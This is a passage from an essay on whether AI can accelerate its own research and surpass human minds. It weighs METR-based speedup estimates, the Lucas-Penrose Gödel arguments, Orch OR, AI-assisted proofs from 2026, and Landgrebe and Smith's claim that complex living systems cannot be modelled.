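Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates its implications in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If effective compute grows twice as fast while training compute grows at the same rate as before, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. After allowing for the easy ideas that the faster pace has already used up, Cotra estimates a speedup of about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally. These numbers imply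 steeply diminishing returns, since twice the progress takes ten times the labour. But AI labour can grow tenfold far more quickly than a human workforce can, so the acceleration could still reinforce itself.

This is the best evidence so far that p is above 1, but it is not very strong. If AI made progress 1.7 times as fast while effective compute grew tenfold, the formula gives p ≈ 1.2, and if effective compute grew a hundredfold, p ≈ 1.1. At the bottom of METR's range, p is barely distinguishable from 1. A more basic problem is that some acceleration is bound to happen when machines first join the human researchers, and it can fade later if each new idea takes more work to find than the improved machines can supply. Not every acceleration comes from feedback, either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines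 many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. That roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning.

METR's report also had a large effect on forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the much-discussed scenario AI 2027. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November at under 4%.

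The forecasts are not independent evidence about p, since the models behind them contain assumptions about feedback. One model assumes a "software-only singularity", in which better software alone keeps progress accelerating. The simplest of the methods is more informative. It extends the recent pace with no further acceleration and still puts the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its settings. So the date hardly depends on whether p is above 1, although what happens afterwards does. The group's record gives some reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their earlier scenario against measured progress and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

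## Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds outrun machines

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that a machine could beat people at every intellectual activity. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose use a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that no machine can even match people in mathematics. If they are right, the human mind is not a computer, and nobody could build a computer with all of a person's cognitive abilities, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains.

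### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and exact rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the slightly stronger form that the logician Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, applies to any formal system F that meets three conditions:

- A computer can list F's theorems.
- F contains basic arithmetic, including the addition and multiplication of whole numbers.
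- F is consistent.

For every such F, there is a statement about whole numbers that F can neither prove nor disprove.

The theorem needs all three conditions. A system that took every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom would be complete, but no computer could list its theorems. Arithmetic with addition alone has a complete system. An inconsistent system proves every statement, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

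Gödel gave every formula and proof in F a number, which turns claims about proofs in F into claims about numbers. This let him construct an arithmetical statement G that is true exactly when F does not prove G. If F proved G, it would also prove by calculation that such a proof exists, and therefore that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

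G is closely related to the halting problem. Suppose a program searches F's proofs one by one and halts if it finds a proof of G. G amounts to the claim that this program never halts. Penrose uses the term "P-sentence" for any claim that a particular program never halts.

G is unprovable in F, but if we add G as an axiom, the new system can prove it, although the new system has an unprovable statement of its own. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind, with slightly more arithmetic, cannot prove its own consistency. F can prove that if F is consistent then G is true, so if F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G.

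### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and of initial assumptions. What it can produce as true therefore corresponds to the theorems of a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel formula that it cannot produce as true.
3. We, standing outside the system, can see that the formula is true.
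4. So a mind can do something that this machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.
5. The same holds for any machine that anyone cares to specify, so minds are not machines.

Turing's halting theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies directly to machines. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, explains that he chose Gödel's theorem because it also raises questions about truth.

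Turing had already objected in 1950 that a person who wins this way beats only one machine, and that another machine could supply the missing answer. Lucas replies that beating one machine at a time is enough, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine has to specify which one, and Lucas can then find a formula that defeats it. An opponent may add that formula to the machine's axioms, or program it to keep adding Gödel formulas forever, but the result is a different machine with a Gödel formula of its own. Lucas argues that random choices do not help either. If they are unrestricted, the machine will assert falsehoods, and if they are restricted to valid steps, it still proves only what the formal system allows.

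Step 1 is open to doubt because the rules a machine obeys are different from the statements it asserts. A computer can follow its program perfectly and still print "2 + 2 = 5". Gödel's theorem limits the assertions only if they are consistent and a computer can list them. The philosopher Carl Hempel and the logician Hartley Rogers argued that a fair model of the mind should also be able to reason non-deductively. Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements provisionally and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas answers that such a machine still follows rules, so one can construct a Gödel formula for it.

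That answer is too quick, because there may be no computer that can list the statements the machine never takes back. Suppose we ask a machine whether some program halts. It answers "no" at once, and changes its answer to "yes" if the program stops. Its final answer is correct for every program, which no machine could achieve if it weren't allowed to change its answers. But nobody can tell when a "no" is final. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold studied such trial-and-error machines in 1965. They are ordinary Turing machines, and because they can retract answers, they resemble working mathematicians more closely than a machine that never retracts a theorem does.

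### Do mathematicians know that they are consistent?

Even if we accept step 1, step 3 has a gap, which Putnam pointed out in 1960. We can prove only that *if* the machine is consistent, then its Gödel formula is true, and the machine can prove that too. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that it is consistent, and for a complicated machine there may be no way to find out.

Recognising consistency in every case is as hard as recognising every program that runs for ever. For any program p, we can add the axiom "p never halts" to basic arithmetic. If p halts, we can prove this in basic arithmetic by tracing its steps, so the new system is inconsistent. If p never halts, the new axiom is true and the system is consistent. Someone who could always tell which of these systems are consistent could therefore solve the halting problem. If Lucas's claim to beat every consistent machine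 relies on this ability, he is assuming that minds do something uncomputable, which is what he set out to prove.

Lucas could reply that he needs to know only about machines meant to model his own mind, and that these must be consistent because he is. Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answers that people are "not so much inconsistent as fallible", because an inconsistent system would assert anything, whereas people correct contradictions when they find them. He adds that the second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency from inside the system, and that a mind may rely on informal arguments instead.

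Lucas is surely right that people do not assert everything. But people can be determined to remove contradictions without knowing whether any are left. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a system of logic in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902. W. V. Quine published a system in 1940, and Rosser soon found a contradiction in that too. Both men had believed their axioms. A machine could correct itself in the same way and treat its own consistency as a well-supported hypothesis, and Lucas's informal arguments establish no more than that for people.

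Lucas's argument against machines can also be turned against Lucas himself. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, and nobody would conclude from this that he is less intelligent than his readers.

### Penrose's new argument

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and revised it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). An algorithm is sound if everything it proves is true. In the basic version of his argument, Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not establish truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. This conclusion is weaker than Lucas's because mathematicians could still be using an unsound algorithm, or a sound one they cannot recognise as sound.

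The 1994 book has a further argument meant to deal with this. Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics, complains that only one of them, Chalmers, had addressed it. "I am F" is his shorthand for "F contains every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use", and the argument runs:

1. Suppose that I am F. I need not know that this is true.
2. Then F is sound, because F contains only methods of valid proof.
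3. Let F′ be F together with the statement "I am F". On my supposition, F′ is also sound.
4. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just seen that this sentence is true if I am F, and F′ should contain everything I can see on that supposition.
6. So I can see something beyond F′, which is a contradiction. I am not F, whatever system F is.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thinks this argument much more interesting and novel than the basic one. He objects to step 2 because nobody can consistently be certain that all of their own reasoning is sound. The problem appears with a sentence S that is true exactly when I do not accept S. If I accepted S, it would be false, so if I am sure that I accept only truths, I can conclude that I do not accept S. But that makes S true, and once I see this, I accept it. This contradiction arises without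 assuming that I am a computer, so it seems to come from the belief in one's own soundness, and uncomputable minds would face it too.

Penrose replies that the paradox disappears if we restrict the argument to P-sentences. S is not a P-sentence, because it does not claim that some program never halts. He imagines a believer that asserts exactly the true P-sentences, and says it could privately believe in its own soundness without contradiction. This is correct, but such a believer is a hypercomputer by definition. The example shows that an uncomputable mind can trust itself without contradiction, but not whether people have such a mind, or could know it if they did.

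In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), the logician Solomon Feferman checked the technical details and found that Penrose had confused omega-consistency, a stronger property than consistency, with a P-sentence, and had used "sound" in more than one sense. Penrose accepted both points and corrected the mistake in later printings, since the argument works equally well with the ordinary Gödel sentence. Penrose also observes that Feferman, though not a computationalist, thought the effort Penrose had put into these arguments might be "largely wasted".

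The philosopher Peter Koellner examined the question most carefully in a pair of 2018 papers, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized*. He stated explicit axioms for knowledge and truth so that each step could be checked. The axioms prove Gödel's 1951 claim that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve, but they can't prove or refute either half on its own. Penrose's new argument also needs a notion of truth that applies to sentences about truth, which can lead to paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". Koellner found that the argument still fails in a consistent theory that allows sentences about truth.

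### A program that nobody can identify

Despite both arguments, the human mind could be a machine if people cannot recognise its program as their own. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested this in 1967. Putnam similarly objected to *Shadows of the Mind* that a program that simulates a mathematician might be far too long for anyone to understand, let alone prove sound. The logician Timothy Carlson later proved that the idea is coherent. In a standard formal theory of knowledge, a mind that knows only truths can be a machine, and can even know that it is one, as long as it does not know which machine it is.

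Penrose accepts that this is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. The program would have to handle mathematics beyond the usual axioms of set theory, and there was no selection pressure for it, because set theory was no use to our remote ancestors. He thinks evolution favoured a general and uncomputable ability to understand. If engineers instead produced such a program by training a machine, he argues, they could work out the formal system behind it because they would know the training procedure.

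The evolutionary argument assumes that a general ability to understand could not be computable, which is the point in dispute. Knowing the training procedure doesn't help much either. Engineers have a complete copy of every neural network they train and can run it as often as they like, but this does not let them determine whether everything it will ever assert about numbers is true. Penrose also thinks that mathematicians do not follow obscure rules, since they can reduce each proof to simple steps. But a proof can be simple to check even if the process that found it was extremely complicated.

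### The idealised mathematician

Real mathematicians die, forget things and make mistakes. People will only ever prove a finite list of theorems, and a simple program can print any finite list. So no record of their work could show that mathematicians do something uncomputable. The argument therefore has to be about what an ideal mathematician could do with unlimited time and memory.

Penrose says that this ideal is his subject. He regards individual errors as correctable. He asks how mathematicians could aim at an uncomputable standard of truth, and even get close to it, if they were only computers. He also warns that anyone who thinks mathematical reasoning is fundamentally unsound is attacking the foundations of science.

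One answer to his question is that programs often approximate uncomputable things. No program can identify every program that runs forever, but a good one can identify many of them, and better ones can identify more. As for the warning, a person can believe that mathematics is sound without claiming to prove it. Feferman argued elsewhere that most of the mathematics used in science needs only axioms about as strong as those of ordinary arithmetic, so science would survive problems in the more ambitious parts of set theory.

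Lucas's claim that a mind can always outdo a machine also depends on idealising the mathematician. Adding the Gödel sentence of a system F₀ to that system gives a new system F₁, doing the same to F₁ gives F₂, and so on. Combining all of these gives a system with its own Gödel sentence, so the process can continue from there, through larger and larger infinite numbers of steps. Continuing past each infinite stage requires a rule that correctly describes all the steps so far, and no program can recognise every correct rule. An ideal mathematician would outdo a machine only by recognising correct rules that the machine could not. Real mathematicians lose track quite early, and there is no evidence that their ability to recognise such rules is unlimited.

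### Quantum physics in the brain

Penrose believes that the mind depends on the brain and that the brain obeys the laws of physics. If those laws were computable, a Turing machine could simulate a mathematician's brain and produce the same proofs. So his conclusion about mathematics commits him to uncomputable physics and to brains that use it. He rejects step A of the four-step argument from physics to unlimited intelligence, which says that a computer can simulate every physical process.

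Known physics does not obviously provide what he needs. The equation that governs an undisturbed quantum system is computable, at least for the kinds of system found in a brain, and the outcome of a measurement is random, which does not help anyone prove theorems. Penrose therefore looks to the change that happens in a measurement, when a superposition (a combination of several possible states) gives way to a single state. He proposes that gravity causes this collapse, after a time of roughly

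τ ≈ ħ/E,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E measures how much the gravitational fields of the superposed states differ. The larger the difference, the sooner the collapse. He also suggests that the outcome is neither determined by computable rules nor purely random, but he has no equation for how nature selects it.

The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape and move materials around. According to his joint theory with Penrose, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), the proteins in many microtubules enter a shared superposition, and each collapse produces a moment of consciousness. When the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland attacked the model in 1995, Penrose and Hameroff replied together, with Penrose addressing the logic and physics and Hameroff the biology.

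The best-known physical objection is decoherence: contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, and a brain is warm and wet. Hameroff links conscious moments to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles a second, so a superposition has to last about 25 milliseconds. By the formula, E is then about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, about a trillion times less than the typical thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature. Unless the superposition is almost perfectly isolated, its surroundings will destroy it before gravity can. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions in microtubules would last only about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had assumed too large a distance between the superposed states. They calculated 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, still at least 250 times too short, and suggested that ordered water and gel around the microtubules could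 make the superpositions last long enough.

Later experiments have not confirmed the theory. In 2024 one group found a collective quantum effect in microtubules at room temperature, but it involves light and lasts only a tiny fraction of a second. Another found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules matter for anaesthesia, but ordinary chemistry could explain the delay. An underground experiment in Italy, reported in 2021, ruled out the simplest version of gravitational collapse, which would produce faint radiation. Penrose's defenders say that his version would not produce this radiation. Nobody has shown that superpositions in living neurons last anywhere near 25 milliseconds.

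Even evidence that the brain uses long-lived superpositions would fall well short of establishing Penrose's claim. Such a brain would be a quantum computer, which a Turing machine can simulate, however slowly. Penrose would still need evidence that the collapse of those superpositions is uncomputable, and an explanation of how an uncomputable event in a protein could help someone see that a Gödel sentence is true.

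### Can a machine build something above its own level?

Bringsjord uses the possibility that minds are uncomputable to argue against the singularity. Suppose that one Turing machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and so on. A single Turing machine could run the first and then each machine designed after it, so the series never computes anything that one Turing machine could not. If people are hypercomputers, able to compute things that no Turing machine can, then no machine in the series will ever match them, let alone start an intelligence explosion that surpasses them.

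If people might be hypercomputers, then Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI, is not certain, so Bringsjord does not need to prove that people are hypercomputers. Bringsjord and Bringsjord go further in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. They allow three grounds for believing in something momentous that nobody has yet seen: a deductive argument, direct observation, or faith. They find that the deductive arguments for the singularity fail and that nobody has observed a singularity, so believers must be relying on faith. Writing in 2011, they also say that any sharp toddler could use language far better than a computer, and they count this as evidence against the singularity.

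The mathematics is right, but it is about what machines compute rather than what they can build. A Turing machine can print a blueprint for any device with a finite description, and if physics allows hypercomputers, a robot could build one from its blueprint. Bringsjord has to assume that building the new machines is a computable process. That assumption is awkward for someone who thinks people might be hypercomputers, since brains would then be examples that engineers could study and copy.

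The more important reply is that an intelligence explosion doesn't require machines to compute anything a Turing machine can't. A program that plays chess badly and one that beats every grandmaster are both Turing machines. Faster hardware, more memory and better algorithms don't take a machine beyond that limit, and none of the growth rates in the singularity arguments depends on exceeding it.

Bringsjord and Bringsjord's three grounds also leave out ordinary inference from evidence, which is how people predict eclipses and recessions. Certainty is too high a standard for a forecast. Their comparison with a toddler was reasonable in 2011, but by their own standard of direct observation, what computers can now do with language is evidence against their position.

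### What AI proved in autumn 2026

Besides OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, AI systems contributed to several of the largest mathematical results in decades. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how much the number of primes up to any point can differ from a standard estimate. In October an AI proved a weaker version, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the proof.

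On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

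The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers have been proved unable to accept a false result, but those proofs assume set theory. Gödel's second theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable, whoever does the checking.

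Claude needed less human help with the invariant subspace problem. In a finite-dimensional space of complex vectors, every linear transformation maps some line into itself. The problem asks whether, similarly, every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting used in quantum mechanics, maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. A five-page paper signed by Claude, which Anthropic released on 2 December, proves that the answer is no. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal research model found the argument on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and helped improve the writing. The model built its counterexample as a limit of operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, after reading a construction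 from an October result by OpenAI on a related problem.

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so someone has to compare the two. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on ℓ²* (2026) made this comparison and found that the formal statement matches the intended one. Three separate checkers also accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

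The history of this problem also shows how far real mathematicians are from Penrose's ideal. Matemáticas y sus fronteras recalls that Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced the opposite answer in 2013 but withdrew their proof after a gap appeared within days. Per Enflo, who helped settle the corresponding problem for more general spaces in the 1980s, argued for the same answer as Cowen and Gallardo in 2023. A 940-page human-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on the day Alpöge released his proof, and Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

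None of this contradicts Gödel's theorem or refutes Penrose's argument. Claude runs on digital computers, so a Turing machine with a supply of random numbers could reproduce everything it does. Anything proved in Lean is a theorem of a fixed formal system, so a computer could in principle have found it by listing that system's theorems one after another. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out such proofs, but it does imply that if Lean's logic is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that can't be proved in Lean.

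The results do refute a practical conclusion that many people drew from the theorem, that computers would never do creative mathematics at the highest level. The Riemann hypothesis is even one of Penrose's P-sentences. A program can test a known equivalent of the hypothesis on each whole number in turn and stop at the first failure, and the proof shows that it will never stop. So either a computable system has some understanding, or it can recognise truths of this kind without any.

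Defenders of the argument can point out that people supplied much of the insight, since Claude learned from human mathematics and Alpöge guided it for months. That point is fair for the Riemann hypothesis, but weaker for the invariant subspace problem, and weaker still for the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which, as Torres notes, came from a single prompt. To show a human advantage, someone would have to find a mathematical truth that people can establish and a machine cannot. The Gödel sentence of Lean's logic is not a good candidate. People believe it because they trust the axioms, and an AI model can accept it for the same reason.

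## The claim that living systems cannot be modelled

Unlike Penrose, some critics of machine intelligence don't rely on new physics. They accept that brains obey the known laws of nature, but argue that nobody will ever model a brain, or any living system, well enough to simulate it on a computer. Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the fullest version of this argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). They defended it again in October 2026, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

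### No model, no machine

Landgrebe and Smith define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes with the human world about as well as people do. Slightly simplified, the book's argument is:

1. The only way to build an AGI is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
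3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

A singularity would need an AGI, so they conclude that a singularity is impossible too. They also say that no machine will ever have even the general abilities of a crow. Faster computers would not help, because the obstacle is a lack of models rather than a lack of speed.

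The model does not have to be perfect. It has to be "adequate", meaning that any errors are too small to matter for the purpose, and "synoptic", meaning that an engineer could use it to build the system or reproduce its behaviour. "Complex" is also a technical term. The philosopher Jonathan Simon lists the book's seven marks of a complex system in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (2023):

- Its boundaries, its parts and even the kinds of part it has change over time.
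- Its parts have different roles, and these affect how they interact.
- Several of the basic forces of physics act in it at once.
- It is non-ergodic, so averages over many cases are a poor guide to any single case.
- Energy from outside keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- Its behaviour depends on surroundings that keep changing.
- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can lead to large ones later.

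Organisms have all seven. Landgrebe and Smith contrast them with "logic systems", such as most engineered devices, whose behaviour we can predict from equations.

### Averages that nobody experiences

Ergodicity is the most precise part of the argument. Take a quantity that varies over time, such as the number that comes up when someone keeps throwing a die. We can average it in two ways, by following one thrower for a very long time or by looking at a huge number of throwers at one moment. For a fair die, both averages are 3.5. A process is ergodic, with respect to a quantity X, if the two averages agree:

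lim(T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

The left-hand side is the average over time in a single run, and E[X] is the average over all possible runs. Now suppose each thrower first tosses a coin to choose between a die with a 1 on every face and a die with a 6 on every face. This process is non-ergodic, because the average over all throwers is still 3.5 but each person's average over time is either 1 or 6.

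Landgrebe and Smith borrow a more interesting example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth goes up by half or down by 40%, which means multiplying it by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But over a long game a player gets about as many wins as losses, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with £100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,000, but the median player has 52p and only about 14% of players are ahead. After 1,000 rounds, about one player in 7,000 is ahead. A few extremely lucky players account for the growth in the average.

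The gamble shows how badly an average can mislead, but it is easy to model. A few lines of code can simulate it, and the calculation above predicts what happens to a typical player. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, but say that the example does not carry over to real complex systems because they lack such regularity. In that case, non-ergodicity alone does not make a system impossible to model, so their argument has to rely on the other marks of complexity.

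### Training data and the world afterwards

Landgrebe and Smith use ergodicity to argue that machine learning cannot produce general intelligence. Engineers train a model by adjusting it until it makes few errors on a set of examples. Statistical theory can then guarantee a low error rate on new cases if there are enough examples and the new cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour never meets the condition of a constant distribution, because people keep doing and saying new things in changing circumstances. On their account, a model's training will therefore never cover all the situations in which it is used, so a low error rate in training does not guarantee a low error rate in use.

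Landgrebe and Smith are right that the world changes and that the guarantee then lapses. But non-ergodicity does not cause the mismatch between the training data and what comes later. The odds in Peters's gamble are the same in every round, so a program that learned them from one player's first thousand rounds would be just as accurate about the next thousand. Losing the guarantee also does not make failure certain. People have no such guarantee either, since nobody's schooling comes from the same distribution as their working life. Landgrebe and Smith answer that people can respond well to a new situation without any preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. That may be a good definition, but it does not explain why a program couldn't do the same.

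They also predict that machines will fail on sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, so nearly every paragraph a user types is new to the model. The prediction has to be about new *kinds* of situations, which are much harder to identify in advance.

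Their criticism of the opposite argument is better. Some defenders of AI cite the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough neural network can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network. It also applies only when there is a fixed function to match, and there may be no such function for human behaviour in a changing world. So the theorem removes one possible obstacle to AGI but doesn't show that AGI is possible.

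### Computable but unknown

Landgrebe and Smith concede in the 2026 paper: "We do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known". They claim that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions. For a brain, they say, obtaining these would mean specifying the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain keeps exchanging energy and information.

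Whether people can model a process is therefore a different question from whether it is computable. For example, a short program can produce a good cipher's coded messages, but someone who sees only the messages and doesn't have the key cannot, in practice, predict the next one. The halting problem is the reverse case, because we know exactly how the machine works, but no program can determine in every case whether it will halt.

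Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists who think everything obeys the laws of physics. They doubt the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, but their argument does not require it to be false. Even in a fully computable universe, people might never find the right model of a brain. In the four-step argument from physics to unlimited intelligence, they dispute that anyone could carry out step B, the simulation of a brain.

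This makes their position more plausible than Penrose's but harder to prove, because it depends on what people will be able to measure and discover. The figure of 10²⁶ particles matters only if a brain's intelligence depends on the exact state of each one, which is unlikely. Heat constantly jostles the molecules in a brain, and people can still think when they have a fever or have drunk coffee. A coarser model of neurons and their connections might be enough. Nobody has built one that reproduces human intelligence, but Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that doing so is impossible.

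They add that even an exact simulation of a brain would produce only one possible course of events, so it would not predict an open environment. That is true but beside the point, because a person's life is also a single course of events, and an intelligent machine has to act sensibly in the world, not forecast it.

### Do people have such models?

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), Simon separates two arguments in Landgrebe and Smith's work. He calls the first the coping argument:

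1. Nobody can adequately model some of the complex systems around us, such as the weather, markets and other people.
2. People cope with these systems.
3. If our brains were computers, we could cope only by modelling the systems adequately.
4. So our brains are not computers.

Simon accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but objects that "cope" is ambiguous. It could mean doing as well as someone who had adequate models, but people do not cope in that sense. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack sun cream and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market. If "cope" only means getting by with rules of thumb, then people do cope, but a computer can follow rules of thumb too. Simon adds that computer models of hurricanes, despite their faults, are arguably the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes.

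Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument fails in this form but deny that it is theirs. But the objection still applies to their case against machine learning. If people manage in a changing world without adequate models of it, the lack of such models can't be what stops machines from doing the same.

### A brain, but nobody's in particular

The second argument, about emulation, is closer to the book. Its premises are that a brain is too complex to model adequately and that no one can emulate a brain without an adequate model, and its conclusion is that brains are not computers. Simon replies by distinguishing between predicting what a particular system will do and simulating how such systems generally behave. It is often impossible to predict exactly where a particular hurricane will go, but much easier to simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, there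 may never be a model that predicts how a particular person will make a difficult choice, but AGI does not require one. It requires a system with human-level intelligence, whose choices may differ from those of any actual person.

Simon gives the example of 1980s drum machines, which still made music even though they forced each beat onto a fixed grid and so could not copy a human drummer's timing. He also points out that we can't predict an artificial neural network in detail without knowing its exact settings, because a small change to one connection can eventually lead to very different behaviour. So the fact that a system is hard to predict isn't evidence that it is doing something other than computing.

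The book also gives a shorter argument that computers cannot model complex systems. On this argument, a running program is part of a computer, and a computer is a logic system, so it can only model logic systems. Simon answers that this confuses what a model is made of with what it represents. A weather forecast is still a forecast of the weather even though it runs on a chip that works in an orderly way.

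Landgrebe and Smith could say instead that intelligence comes from the complexity itself, so a machine would need to be complex too. Simon doubts this, and adds that software may already have the required features. A neural network's settings keep changing during training, and their final values can depend on their initial ones. Landgrebe and Smith insist that such programs only imitate some of what a complex system does. That may be a good reason to deny that a program is alive, but it is a weaker reason to deny that it could be an AGI, because their own definition allows a machine to qualify by dealing with problems as well as people do.

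### No proof of impossibility

The computer scientist William Rapaport objects that nobody has proved any of this. His paper *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no possible mathematics could. The book asserts the second claim but supports only the first.

Landgrebe and Smith say they mean mathematical impossibility, and they give the halting problem as an example. But Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, whereas their book examines existing kinds of model and argues that each falls short. They reply that a successful method would need a discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and suggests that physicists before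 Newton could have said the same about calculus.

Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which would break a well-tested law of physics, but they do not name any law that an adequate model of a brain would break. Rapaport points out that the book comes close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model reliably. That definition would make step 3 of their argument true automatically, but they would then have to show that the brain is a complex system.

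Rapaport's other main objection is to step 1, the claim that AGI requires emulating a brain. In Rapaport's terms, emulating a system means copying how it works, while simulating it means only producing the same results, by any method. Aircraft fly without feathers, and a self-driving car can drive differently from a human, and even crash sometimes, as long as it is at least as safe. So a machine could learn a skill without anyone understanding how brains perform it. Machine learning normally works this way, since engineers choose a training method and the model learns its own way of doing the task.

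Rapaport adds that a useful model must leave things out, because a creature that took account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act. Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never asked for a perfect model. In their view, mathematics captures only regularities, so it cannot capture intelligence at any level of accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with their 2026 paper, where they call large language models computable partial models of a complex system and say in a footnote that such models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. Their argument sets no limit on how much more partial models could do.

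In 2024, Rapaport thought that language models only appeared to understand language, and that statistical learning would have to be combined with explicit reasoning. But he treated the missing abilities as research problems, because nobody had shown that they were uncomputable.

### Uses that nobody can list

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and two colleagues go further, because they claim that organisms do things no computer can. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an organism. A step lets us climb, and a locked door keeps us out. Their argument is roughly as follows:

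1. A generally intelligent system has to find and use new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. A screwdriver can also open a tin of paint, hold a door open or scrape putty off a window.
3. Nor can we deduce one use from another. An engine block makes a good paperweight, but this does not tell us that its corners could crack a coconut.
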